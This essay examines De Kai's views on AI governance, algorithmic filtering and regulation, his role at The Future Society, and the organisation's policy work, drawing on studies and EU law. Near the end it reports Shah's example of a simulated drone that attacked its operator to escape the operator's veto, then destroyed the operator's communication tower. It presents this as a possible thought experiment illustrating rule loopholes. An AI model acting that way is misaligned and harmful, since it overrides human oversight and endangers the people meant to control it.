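# De Kai on AI governance, regulation and The Future Society

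## De Kai's roles at The Future Society and in AI policy

De Kai is a computer scientist who did early work on machine translation and now writes and speaks about how societies should live with artificial intelligence. He is a computer science professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and also holds the title of Distinguished Research Scholar at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, California, according to the Georgetown Center for Digital Ethics' event page *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer De Kai speaks at Georgetown* (2025). He wrote *Raising AI* (MIT Press, 2025), served briefly on a Google advisory council, and joined the board of The Future Society, an independent nonprofit that works on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company practices that steer how people build and use AI.

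### From web translation to *Raising AI*

De Kai, whose surname is Wu, began working on natural language processing in the 1980s as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for ‘parenting’ AI* (2025). He came to specialize in statistical translation, in which a program learns how two languages correspond from large collections of translated text instead of from rules written by linguists. In a 1997 paper he described a grammar that generates a sentence and its translation together. The parts of each phrase can appear only in the same order in both languages or in reverse order, which leaves few enough arrangements for a computer to search.

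He also built an early translation service for the web. Two speaking agencies describe its influence on later services differently. The Harry Walker Agency's speaker page *De Kai* says his translator "spawned" those of Google, Yahoo and Microsoft, while Speakers Connect writes more modestly of "laying the groundwork". The modest claim is safer, since both agencies are promoting him as a speaker. His standing among specialists is easier to establish, because the Association for Computational Linguistics made him one of seventeen Founding Fellows, according to TEDxSanMigueldeAllende's *De Kai*, a biography written when he still planned to call his book *Artificial Children*.

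That earlier title was also his name for AI systems that learn by imitating the people who use them. These systems adjust themselves to examples instead of following behaviour that engineers have written out line by line, and people supply most of the examples by writing, clicking and watching. A recommender system, for instance, selects and ranks the posts, videos or products that each user sees. It records what a person lingers over and uses the record to choose what to show that person, and similar people, next. De Kai concludes that users set an example whether they mean to or not, much as parents do. "We are the training data," he said in a talk at Georgetown University in October 2025. He also hopes the comparison with parents will motivate people, since most adults, he writes, want to become better versions of themselves once they have children.

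Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human goals or values, and researchers mostly treat it as a technical problem for the companies that train the systems. De Kai gives the public part of this job. His comparison of users to parents works well for how AI systems imitate people, but less well for how much control people have over them. A parent watches one child and can correct it, whereas a single user contributes a tiny part of the data, and a company decides which data to keep and what the system should maximise. De Kai also wants companies to answer for algorithmic censorship, his term for an AI system's decisions about what a person does not see, and he considers regulation necessary but not sufficient.

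### Google's advisory council of 2019

De Kai briefly had a chance to advise Google on the ethics of its work on AI and related technologies such as facial recognition. In March 2019 the company announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, including De Kai, and planned four meetings over the year.

A dispute over the membership began within days. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, when Google's military work was already a source of tension with its staff. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. De Kai's biographies still mention the appointment,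 and Penguin Random House's author page *De Kai* describes him as one of the "eight inaugural members".

The council never gave Google any ethical advice, so the episode does not show whether the company would have followed it. It does show a weakness in the council's design. Google chose the members, set the term and the number of meetings, and could end the council by announcement. After Acquisti withdrew, James and the six other remaining members lost their seats and had no means of contesting the decision. An advisory body on those terms lasts only as long as the company finds it worth the trouble, so it is poorly placed to tell the company things it would prefer not to hear.

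### The board seat at The Future Society

The Future Society's annual US tax returns, collected on ProPublica's *Future Society Inc* page, list De Kai as an unpaid director every year from 2019 to 2024, under the name De Kai Wu until 2022. ProPublica's data for 2016 to 2018 include no directors' names, so he may have joined before 2019.

The returns list De Kai as "Director", while his biographies call him an "independent director", meaning a board member who oversees an organisation without being on its staff. The returns show zero pay for him, which fits that description. Neither the returns nor the biographies list any duties specific to him. In general, the directors of a US nonprofit are jointly responsible for its finances and for appointing and supervising its chief executive, while the staff run the programmes. The Future Society's chief executive is Nicolas Moës, an economist, who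 is also secretary of the board according to the IAPP's speaker page *Nick Moës*.

Whether De Kai is still on the board is slightly less certain. The South China Morning Post wrote in June 2025 that he "has served" on the board, which could describe a current or a past seat. Two biographies describe him in the present tense as an independent director. One is from Speakers Connect and mentions a paperback of *Raising AI* due in June 2026. The other is from his own website and is reproduced in *De Kai*, by the Hong Kong arts organisation Videotage. The tax returns show that he was a director from 2019 at the latest. They note other people's departures (one director's entry for 2023 reads "Through 10/23") but give no sign that De Kai left before the end of 2024. ProPublica's latest return covers 2024, so the biographies are the only evidence for 2025 and 2026.

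### What the organisation does

Nicolas Miailhe co-founded The Future Society in 2014 and first incubated it at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the OECD's profile *Nicolas Miailhe*. The organisation was very small when De Kai's name first appeared in its tax returns. In 2019 it spent about $512,000, finished the year with slightly more debts than assets, and earned two thirds of its revenue from fees for services. By 2024 its revenue had reached $3.4 million, 96% of it from contributions.

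In some of its earlier work, The Future Society advised individual governments. InfluenceWatch's profile *The Future Society* lists support for AI policies in Ghana and Tunisia. According to the organisation's staff page *Niki Iliadis*, it also helped draft the national AI policy that Rwanda's cabinet approved in April 2023.

Europe became a second centre of activity. Moës took part in work on drafting and enforcing the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The Future Society's *TFS supports the approval of the EU AI Act* (2024) urged member states and the European Parliament to pass the law, citing its ban on social scoring, its transparency duties for all providers of general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots), and its compulsory testing of models that could pose risks to society as a whole. It added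 that a replacement law would take at least two more years. The statement was advocacy, and it claimed overwhelming support for the Act among industry groups, small businesses, academics and civil society. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), by contrast, describes a law "dogged by disputes and disagreements".

The same disputes resumed over the code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed to it, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). The Future Society published five recommendations for improving the third draft. The final version appeared in July 2025, shortly before the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. In May 2026 The Future Society followed up with a memo on the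 phrase "state of the art", the level of safety and security that the most advanced providers must meet. It argued that the phrase should refer to a continuing process that the wider community of experts moves forward.

Its main annual conference is the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, which it co-founded in 2019. The seventh edition brought 140 people to London on 4 December 2025, in partnership with the OECD and UNESCO, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). Panels took up the morning, and two closed afternoon sessions covered "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that governments should prohibit outright, and preparation for serious incidents.

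The incident session shows the organisation's work on AI crises most clearly. Its 36 participants came from 12 countries and included staff of AI companies, government safety institutes and international bodies. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports that they could not assume a shared definition of "incident". Some definitions cover only proven harm, while others include near misses. Some leave out deliberate misuse of a system that works as its makers intended. Participants also observed that incidents mostly come to light through journalists, social media and lawsuits. Once harm occurs, they noted, a model's developer and the company deploying it can each plausibly blame the other, because confidentiality clauses keep them from seeing each other's data.

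The recommendations follow from those complaints. Governments should require reports of severe incidents and open voluntary channels for reporting near misses. They should void non-disclosure agreements that prevent staff from reporting hazards to the authorities. Where fault is impractical to establish, they should consider strict liability, which does not require a victim to prove negligence. The Future Society notes that participants showed support for these ideas but did not reach a consensus. It had already called for a practical version in Washington, a national database of AI incidents, as Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reported.

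### The survey of 44 organisations

*10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025) describes a survey that The Future Society ran with the French think tank Renaissance Numérique to find out what other groups want from AI governance. On 11 February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, 61 participants submitted proposals for filling gaps in AI governance. The organisers condensed these into 15 priorities and then into ten. Between 15 and 25 February, 44 organisations ranked the ten. A first-place ranking earned ten points, second place nine, and so on, and each priority's score is its average across all respondents.

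| Rank | Priority | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legally binding red lines for certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems | 7.25 |
| 2 | Independent audits of general-purpose AI, with penalties for noncompliance | 6.52 |
| 3 | Crisis management and rapid-response protocols | 5.98 |
| 4 | Whistleblower protection | 5.27 |
| 5 | A strong role for civil society, including the Global South | 4.73 |
| 6 | Support for the network of AI safety and security institutes | 4.36 |
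| 7 | Regular independent scientific reports on AI risks | 4.21 |
| 8 | Large "AI for Good" collaborations | 3.77 |
| 9 | Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| 10 | Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

The respondents clearly preferred binding rules to summits and, strikingly, ranked civil society's own participation only fifth. The figures do not support much more than that. Respondents were anonymous and vouched for their own expertise, and the organisers reached them through civil society networks, so the sample probably leans towards groups that already share the organisers' concerns. Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is modest and does not represent civil society as a whole. However, they call the scores a measure of consensus, and an average rank cannot measure consensus. An item that half the groups place first and half place sixth scores 7.5,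 the same as one that half place third and half place fourth. The ten scores also add up to about 49, whereas complete rankings would give 55, so some respondents must have left items unranked.

### Its work in 2026, and De Kai's part in it

During 2026 The Future Society took the survey's first and third priorities to the international level. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Caio Machado of The Future Society, proposes common criteria for deciding when an incident is too serious for one country to handle alone. Machado also co-wrote *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), which sets out six pillars for detecting and managing incidents across borders. The Future Society's publications page lists a September memo on technologies that could verify an international agreement to slow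 AI development, and two October articles on keeping moderate incidents from becoming crises. By 6 November thirty countries and the European Union had endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and The Future Society responded with five steps for carrying it out, beginning with rules that outsiders can check.

De Kai is not listed as an author on the survey (four authors), the paper on escalation (six) or an August brief on AI-enabled weapons in Africa (two). Most entries on the publications page list no author. A director may approve a budget or a strategy without writing, or even agreeing with, each resulting report, and staff have no duty to promote a director's book.

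The Future Society and De Kai also focus on different subjects. The Future Society now describes its field as AI governance and its links with security, sovereignty and geopolitics, and most of its recent work concerns the most powerful models and how governments should respond to them. De Kai told the South China Morning Post that he would rather think of AI as a change in the social climate than as a contest between the United States and China, and he writes at length about the ordinary systems that filter what people read and watch. Those systems do not appear in any of the survey's ten priorities. The closest priority is the second, on audits, which covers checks on bias and transparency in general-purpose AI but leaves open what a company should have to disclose about what its software keeps out of view.

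## What companies owe the public when AI decides what people see

De Kai makes his case for disclosure in chapter 13 of *Raising AI*. The internet grows by billions of items a day, far more than anyone could review, so people have to let software choose for them. A feed or a page of search results might show someone 50 or 100 items and leave out billions. He calls this algorithmic censorship, a term he offers "purely as an objective observation", and he wants companies to answer for it. He worries that people never learn what the software kept from them, and that what voters haven't seen affects their decisions as well as what they have. He concludes that society has to debate the criteria for hiding things, and that companies must make those criteria "fully transparent".

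Most of this argument is hard to dispute, but its conclusion goes further than its premises support. If users cannot see what a filter removes, someone outside the company needs to be able to check it, but that could be a regulator or an auditor rather than the public. Publishing the criteria would not fully solve the problem either, because people would learn how the filter works in general but not what it left out on a given day.

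### Whether ranking is censorship

Censorship ordinarily means that an authority suppresses something it objects to. A feed leaves out most items because the user wouldn't be interested in them, and items far down a ranking can often still be found by scrolling or searching. AI is also used for actual censorship. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) describes how Chinese developers train language models to withhold politically sensitive content, and reports on a leaked dataset of 133,000 items for classifying such content under 38 headings. Using the word "censorship" for both this and a music app's choice of songs blurs an important difference.

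De Kai could reply that the five-thousandth item is effectively hidden from a reader who sees only 50. That is true, but "filtering" conveys this just as well, and his argument doesn't need a stronger word. He also departs somewhat from the neutral sense later in the chapter, where he writes that hiding things on the basis of popularity can amount to "intellectual bullying".

The claim that AI "decides" what people see also needs qualifying. According to HIIG's *Myth* (2021), from a Berlin institute for internet research, users, programmers, data, interfaces and platforms all contribute. The paper rejects both the idea that algorithms control what people see and the idea that they merely mirror users' wishes. The company still sets the software's goal, which is a good reason to direct the demand for disclosure at companies.

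### How omission misleads

De Kai worries more about omission than about lies. In chapter 12 of *Raising AI*, he starts from three standard categories: misinformation (false, but shared without meaning harm), disinformation (false, and shared to cause harm) and malinformation (genuine, but shared to cause harm). He rearranges them into a two-by-two grid that separates malicious sharers from negligent ones, and outright falsehoods from partial truths that omit crucial context. This leaves one cell without a name, so he coins "neginformation" for partial truths that ordinary people pass on carelessly.

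His example in *How Partial Truths Are A Threat To Democracy* (2025), a TEDx talk, is a video of a dozen people beating two others. Viewers pity the two, but the preceding 20 seconds, which the clip leaves out, show the same pair firing guns at an unarmed crowd. Fact-checking would not catch the clip, since nothing in it is fake, and a search for bad actors would miss the uncle who reshares it without meaning harm. Viewers fill the gap with whatever they already believe about the two groups, and they may resist the missing footage if they see it later.

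De Kai also holds that neginformation far exceeds the other kinds in volume and is the most serious of them for democracies. He offers no measurements in the talk, and neginformation would be hard to measure because every clip leaves something out. The shooting itself might look different if viewers also saw the minute before it, and someone has to decide where the crucial context ends.

A critical review, *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* (2026), applies the concept to De Kai's own book. De Kai writes in the book that Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos have "begged for regulation". The reviewer objects that Bezos has publicly opposed regulation, and that Zuckerberg wanted streamlined European rules that would make it easier for Meta to train AI on its users' data. If the reviewer is right, someone who read only the book would have no hint that anything was missing.

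### From a fixed proportion to criteria

To show how hard filtering decisions are, De Kai imagines someone who searches for "climate change is a hoax perpetrated by the Chinese". Most people he asks want the results to include other views as well, but they freeze when he asks how many. The split could be 80/20, 50/50 or 30/70. On a page of 50 items, an 80/20 split would mean 40 that support the hoax claim and 10 that do not. People who do name a figure differ widely, but De Kai finds that their answers form a bell curve. He suggests that society agree on such a curve and that companies train their systems to follow it.

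He then changes the query to "the Earth is flat", and after that to claims that the Holocaust or the Nanjing Massacre never happened. An 80/20 rule would still return 40 items supporting each claim, because it depends on the wording of the query and not on the evidence. It would also fail with true claims, since a search for "the Holocaust happened" would have to return 10 items that do not support it.

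Many people want to change their answer from one query to the next, which De Kai takes as a sign that the proportion should depend on other criteria. These include empirical verifiability, statistical significance, logical consistency, explicit statement of subjective assumptions, absence of fallacies, inclusion of crucial context, and expert consensus. Few if any of the 40 flat-Earth items would meet them.

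Some of this closely matches experiments by Leung and Urminsky (2025), whose paper *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, they randomly assigned people to search Google for either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and the two groups' opinions ended up 1.39 standard deviations apart, a very large gap. In another, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Half received an answer written for relevance and half a balanced one, with the same word limit. The balanced answers changed what people believed, and participants rated them about as useful and relevant as the others. Companies may therefore lose little by broadening what they show.

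De Kai compares one-sided results to sweets for a greedy child, as if users craved them. But in the four studies for which Leung and Urminsky report an answer, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had worded their query to confirm what they already believed. People may not always know or admit their motives, but the figures suggest that many slant their searches without meaning to.

Most of these studies used topics such as caffeine, which has both benefits and risks, so broader results were clearly helpful. They would help less on a topic such as the shape of the Earth. Leung told Biz New Orleans, for *Tulane study reveals online searches reinforce bias*, that the team still had to work out when broader results "could inadvertently increase exposure to inaccurate content". That concern supports De Kai's move from proportions to criteria.

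### Who would apply the criteria

Expert consensus is a useful criterion only if someone can say who the experts are and when they agree. The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* describes a circular problem in which designers can't know that a filter reliably identifies misinformation unless they already know which claims are misinformation, and they often have no independent way to find out. The criterion also conflicts with De Kai's own TEDx talk, where he says the validity of an idea "should not depend on who said it". He could reconcile the two by treating consensus as a fallback for questions that readers can't check, but then it would not have equal standing with the other criteria on the list.

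The criteria can also conflict. A well-supported new finding may contradict the consensus, so ranking software needs a weight for each criterion. The weights hardly matter for a query about whether the Earth is flat, because every criterion favors the same results, but they matter a great deal for a query about immigration or abortion, where cultures differ and people disagree about values as well as facts.

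The bell curve cannot settle such cases, because it shows the range of what people want but not which preference to follow. If the answers centred on 50/50, a company could apply that average to everyone or let each user pick a setting, and the curve doesn't show which is better. Relying on it would also make filtering a popularity contest, which De Kai rejects. He bases the curve on what people told him when he pressed them, not on a survey. It would make more sense for the public to help choose who applies the criteria and to have a way to challenge the results.

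### Chatbots as filters

De Kai extends the argument to chatbots, which he calls "generative censors". A chatbot that summarises a subject leaves out nearly everything written about it, and its fluent answer gives no sign that anything is missing, whereas a page of search results at least shows that there are more results to read. Leung and Urminsky also tested answers from an early version of ChatGPT to one-sided questions. The answers shifted opinion in the direction of the question even though they acknowledged the other side. The effect was smaller than Google's for nuclear energy (0.50 standard deviations) and larger for crime rates (0.53 against 0.29), so these results do not show that chatbots mislead more than search does.

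De Kai simplifies when he describes a chatbot as remixing a selected part of its training data. Training blends the documents into numerical weights, and a model that answers from those weights does not go through the documents and reject some of them. A chatbot that searches the web does select pages, and a company could disclose how. It could also publish how it chose the training data, what standing instructions it gives the model and what its safety filters block. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), input filters can stop a question before it reaches the model, and output filters can alter the answer before the user sees it. The commentary warns that because these filters are opaque, developers could build the means for systematic censorship without anyone noticing.

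### What changing a feed does to people

De Kai told an audience at Georgetown University that people fear what they do not know about other groups, and that this fear grows into hatred and dehumanisation. Field experiments have tested a related idea by changing participants' feeds and measuring affective polarisation, or hostility towards the opposing political party. Participants typically rate their feelings on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

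For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues followed 1,256 American users of X for ten days before the 2024 election. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some participants' feeds, though they could still reach the posts by scrolling. Those participants ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension moved such posts up, and participants became 2.48 degrees colder.

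*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found smaller effects. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. On average, the alternatives lowered an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. One ranking added news from 95 credible and ideologically varied outlets, which comes fairly close to supplying De Kai's missing context. It lowered the index by 0.044 standard deviations, but participants did not learn detectably more about the news, and they reported worse experiences on the platforms.

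Feeds can also influence opinion without making people more hostile. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching feeds in either direction did not affect polarisation. But people who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Moving the other way had no such effect. X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media. It also led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after switching the algorithm off.

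These effects are real but modest, much smaller than De Kai implies when he warns that society "cannot survive the AI age" without good filtering criteria. Feeds may have more influence than the experiments measured, because the first two changed them only in desktop browsers, and none could measure what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone and people adapted what they posted. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect in that case, but nobody has tested it.

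### Trade secrets and manipulation

Technology companies have resisted disclosure by calling their algorithms "secret sauce". De Kai grants that this makes sense "from a narrow free-market perspective", but replies that society cannot let such powerful influencers hide information by secret rules. He compares balanced information to clean water, gas and electricity. The comparison supports a narrower demand than "fully transparent". The public needs to know the standards for drinking water and the test results, but not the design of every pump. By the same reasoning, a platform would publish what its ranking is designed to achieve and what people see, but could keep much of its code secret.

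Disclosure might also help manipulators. De Kai's chapter describes one, Caolan Robertson, a young British video maker who worked for outlets such as InfoWars, which spreads conspiracy theories. Robertson learned which videos YouTube's software would promote, and found that controversial ones did better than balanced ones. He did not need YouTube's code to learn this, so secrecy gives limited protection. Exact weights and detection thresholds would still save other manipulators much trial and error, which is a reason to show those details only to regulators. The danger also depends on what the criteria reward, because provoking outrage is much easier than producing evidence that others can verify.

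Publishing source code would not be enough. X had published its code a few months before Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, but they established what the feed promoted by recording the posts that users saw. The Mozilla Foundation gives a more practical list of disclosures, including a recommender system's general design, the goals and metrics it optimises, and its most important signals.

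### The European Union's rules in 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, already requires some of this. Under Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, platforms must set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria for suggesting items. According to *DSA decoded 10*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, platforms need not disclose every parameter, and the article does not apply to search engines. It would therefore not cover De Kai's climate query if it were typed into Google.

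Article 27 also concerns why users see something, while De Kai asks why they don't. Ranking criteria partly explain both, since raising one item lowers others. A separate article requires platforms to notify users whose posts they remove or demote for breaking the law or the platform's rules, but the readers who would have seen those posts receive no notice.

The Act gives officials much more than it gives the public. According to Freshfields, regulators can demand an explanation of how the largest platforms' and search engines' algorithms work, and the European Commission can order access to the algorithms themselves. Approved researchers can obtain data. The largest services must pay for yearly independent audits. Across all duties under the Act, 79% of the auditors' opinions in the second year were positive and 6% were negative, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the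 Digital Services Act* (2026).

In *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* (2022), Budzinski and Karg warned that the Digital Services Act's transparency rules could remain a "paper tiger", because disclosure alone does not prevent ideological bias. Regulators have since relied heavily on the law's separate requirement that the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had neglected this duty. The concern, as Isola describes it in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026), is that TikTok's feed keeps recommending videos about sadness, isolation or body image to people who have already watched some. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), this was the fifth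 preliminary finding against TikTok, and the company has not yet faced far-reaching consequences.

The Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million, partly because the company had poorly assessed how its recommender and advertising systems helped illegal products spread, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. That case concerned goods the law already forbids. A regulator would find it considerably harder to define a misleading but lawful partial truth, of the kind that worries De Kai most.

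## What regulators, companies and the public should each do

De Kai divides the work of raising AI among three groups. Companies are the schools, since they train the systems. Regulators help decide what the schools teach and set limits on it. Users are the parents, because the systems learn by imitating them. In *Raising AI*, De Kai expects the parents' job to continue even under good laws, because software will still choose items based on what it predicts each person wants.

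Under this plan, companies should train their systems to favour well-supported information and be open about how they do it. The public should debate the trade-offs, and each person should be careful about what they click. Georgetown University quotes De Kai's advice to click more often on stories that explain other cultures or offer contrasting perspectives, and to like or share reasoned discussions instead of insults.

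### What one person's clicks change

This advice works only if the software learns from users' clicks. A typical recommender system combines a record of each user's history with a shared model that the company trains on the behaviour of millions of people. To fill a page, the software uses the shared model and a person's history to estimate how likely that person is to click on or keep watching each item, then ranks the items largely by those estimates.

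If someone changes 20 of their last 200 clicks, they have changed a tenth of their history, so their own recommendations may shift noticeably. If the company trains the shared model on 100 million people with histories of the same length, those 20 clicks make up one billionth of the data.

De Kai's way of counting AIs hides this difference. He gets a world total of 800 billion by counting about 100 for each of 8 billion people, as if everyone had their own YouTube AI. The comparison with parents would fit well if they did, but YouTube's viewers share most of the system, so it is more like one child with over a billion parents.

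Users have limited control even over their own feeds. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation studied more than 20,000 YouTube users who had installed its browser extension. It measured how often YouTube kept recommending videos similar to ones they had rejected, compared with a control group whose rejections never reached YouTube. The "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Mozilla tested rejections, so clicking on a wider range of stories might work better or worse.

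Following an account can have a more lasting effect, as it did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. But the algorithm had prompted those follows, so it was shaping the users' habits at least as much as they were shaping its behaviour.

There is much less evidence that one person's clicks change what other people see. The reviewer in Mindplex's *We are the training data* (2025) concluded from De Kai's book that if he himself likes something, the AIs will "amplify that thing for everyone else", and resolved to like posts less impulsively. He gives no measurements. One person's reaction could matter for a new video with thirty viewers, and a large coordinated group could matter more. Otherwise, much of the public would have to change its habits to alter the shared data, and each person has little to gain from going first. The company would still decide how much weight to give a click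 on a respectful discussion compared with ten minutes spent watching an argument.

### Who the parents are

The review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, bases its main objection on this lack of control. The reviewer likes the idea of raising AI but thinks De Kai has picked the wrong parents. Children also copy siblings, classmates and neighbours, but that does not make those people parents. A parent takes responsibility for a child, controls its early surroundings and shapes its values before it goes out into the world, and users can do none of this for an AI. Clicking on varied content may get a user out of an echo chamber, but the reviewer classes that as harm reduction because the user did not design the system and cannot change it.

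The reviewer then reassigns the roles:

| Group | De Kai's comparison | The reviewer's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientists | Inventors of new species of newborns | Evolution or genetics |
| Engineers who train models | School staff | Parents in early childhood |
| Companies that deploy models | Schools | Parents in later childhood |
| Users | Parents | The surrounding community |
| Regulators | Authorities that guide the schools | Child protective services |

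The reviewer notes that child protective services, which step in when parents fail, are often underfunded and inconsistent, and sometimes harmful. Relying on regulators to make up for developers' failures should therefore worry people. The reviewer also accuses De Kai of generalising carelessly, for instance by saying without a source that neurodivergent people lack common sense. The harshest charge is that De Kai, with his credentials and access, should be pressing the people who build AI, but instead tells readers with far less influence that they are the ones failing.

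That last charge is partly unfair. In a 2025 Strike Graph podcast interview, *The AI Creator's Confession*, De Kai criticises universities for training engineers who do not think about the ethical consequences of what they build. He writes in chapter 13 that parents cannot leave their responsibilities "solely to tech companies and regulators", so he assumes both have some. He also told the Georgetown audience that he works with colleagues on regulation and with colleagues at technology companies on guardrails. As of June 2026, he had not replied to the review in the comments beneath it.

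However, the reviewer has the better argument about control. "We control the training data," De Kai said at Georgetown, addressing people who work in machine learning. That is true of them but not of ordinary users, and De Kai uses the same "we" for both groups. He added that ours is the last generation of humans that will get to parent AIs, because AIs in the laboratories will bring up the later ones. He meant this as a reason for the public to hurry. But if he is right, users' influence is about to shrink while the laboratories' influence grows, which seems a better reason to concentrate on the laboratories than to hurry the public.

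### A parent-teacher association for AI

Individual users have little power, so De Kai calls on them to act together. Since companies are schooling the artificial children, he writes, "all of us parents cannot be absent from the PTA". A PTA, or parent-teacher association, is a voluntary body through which American parents support and lobby their children's school.

Membership would be very wide, since he counts everyone who uses these systems as a parent. Members would discuss how much of a feed should confirm what people already believe and which criteria should change that proportion, the question he puts to his audiences. Companies and regulators would then know what society wants and could train or regulate the systems accordingly. In the book's preface, published as *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, he similarly wants society to "co-create meaningful guidelines" for the AIs that decide what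 people see.

According to the LessWrong review, the book suggests that readers form PTA chapters and directs them to a page on De Kai's website to get involved. Ten months after publication, the reviewer found that the address led to a subscription page for his newsletter, which did not mention PTAs. *Raising AI by De Kai*, the newsletter's entry in the Reletter directory, lists the five latest issues as of June 2026, which cover the Pope's encyclical on AI, a request to invite friends, machine ethics, a supposed investment bubble in one type of AI model, and a preview of the book.

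De Kai's comparison leaves most of the practical questions open. A school's parents are a small group who share a school, whereas a platform's users live all over the world and mostly never meet. Someone would have to decide whether a chapter belongs to a town, a country or a platform, who may vote in it, and how to settle disagreements between chapters. The organisation would also need some way to influence what companies do. American PTAs generally raise money, organise volunteers and lobby, while a school board, usually elected, sets the district's policy.

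The school board would therefore be a better model than the PTA. A board elected by users could have the right to see what a platform trains its ranking to achieve, to demand written answers, and to refer refusals to the regulator. To avoid the fate of Google's advisory council, it would need to get these powers from law. De Kai's proposal for the public would then depend on regulators much more than he suggests.

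### Why De Kai thinks rules fall short

De Kai told the Georgetown audience that guardrails and regulation alone are not going to save us. In the epilogue of *Raising AI*, which the LessWrong review quotes, he writes that "no amount of legal code can compensate for improper parenting". (The reviewer agrees with the sentence and applies it to developers.)

His main reason is that the systems keep learning from people regardless of the law. A government can ban some content, but a feed will still pick from the lawful content that remains according to what users respond to, and plenty of that is misleading or spiteful. This is a good argument against relying on content bans, but a weaker one against rules about the learning itself. For example, a regulator could forbid a company to train a feed to maximise the time children spend on it, and that rule would apply however the children behaved.

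De Kai also argues against relying on rules built into the machine. In *Chasing the Mirage of “Ethical” AI*, a chapter adapted from the book, he calls a rule-based constitution for AI "a pipe dream". He starts with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and rank obedience and self-preservation lower. De Kai imagines an AI driving a vehicle towards five people, with a side track on which it would hit one. Ranking the laws does not help, because turning would injure one person and going straight would let five come to harm, and the same law forbids both.

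He adds that the number of possible contradictions grows quickly with the number of laws. Four laws form 6 pairs that could conflict, and ten laws form 45. If larger groups of laws can also produce conflicts, there are 11 possible conflicts among four laws and 1,013 among ten.

De Kai has two further objections to built-in rules. The first is that AIs mostly communicate, and it is very hard to judge whether telling someone a fact, or leaving it out, will cause harm. The second is that engineers cannot hardwire ethics into a system that learns. He had already made this point in dotmagazine's *Teaching AI to Learn* (2019), where he said that engineers could no more do this than "unscrew a human's head and solder in ethical rules".

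None of this is a strong argument against legislation. Laws also conflict, but courts interpret them, legislatures amend them, and they bind companies, whose staff can read them. A law can require a safety test or impose a fine without settling every dilemma in advance.

People often add that fixed rules have loopholes. This argument fits De Kai's position, but Shah (2026) makes it more clearly in *Raising AI*, a different book with the same title as De Kai's. Chirag Shah describes a simulated military drone that attacked its human operator because the operator could veto its strikes. When its designers penalised attacks on the operator, it destroyed the operator's communication tower. Shah concedes that this may have been only a thought experiment, so it illustrates the worry but doesn't show how often such failures happen. He also uses "parenting" differently from De Kai, to mean relaxing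 strict rules in stages as an AI becomes more capable.

De Kai's remaining reason is that policymakers are struggling to keep up. He told Strike Graph that most of them come from law or politics, and that AI is developing at a pace that challenges even technical people. In medicine and aviation, governments have dealt with this difficulty by giving the detailed work to agencies that employ specialists. But many AI specialists work for the companies that would be regulated, and De Kai says in the same interview that these decisions should not be made by a handful of people or through a process with conflicts of interest.

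### Whether technology chiefs "begged for regulation"

De Kai nevertheless considers regulation necessary, and part of his case is commercial. According to the Kirkus review of *Raising AI*, he thinks companies would prefer industry-wide guidelines and a level playing field, because responsible controls can be unprofitable. If only one platform made its feed less gripping, it might lose advertising to its rivals, but a rule that applied to all of them would remove that disadvantage.

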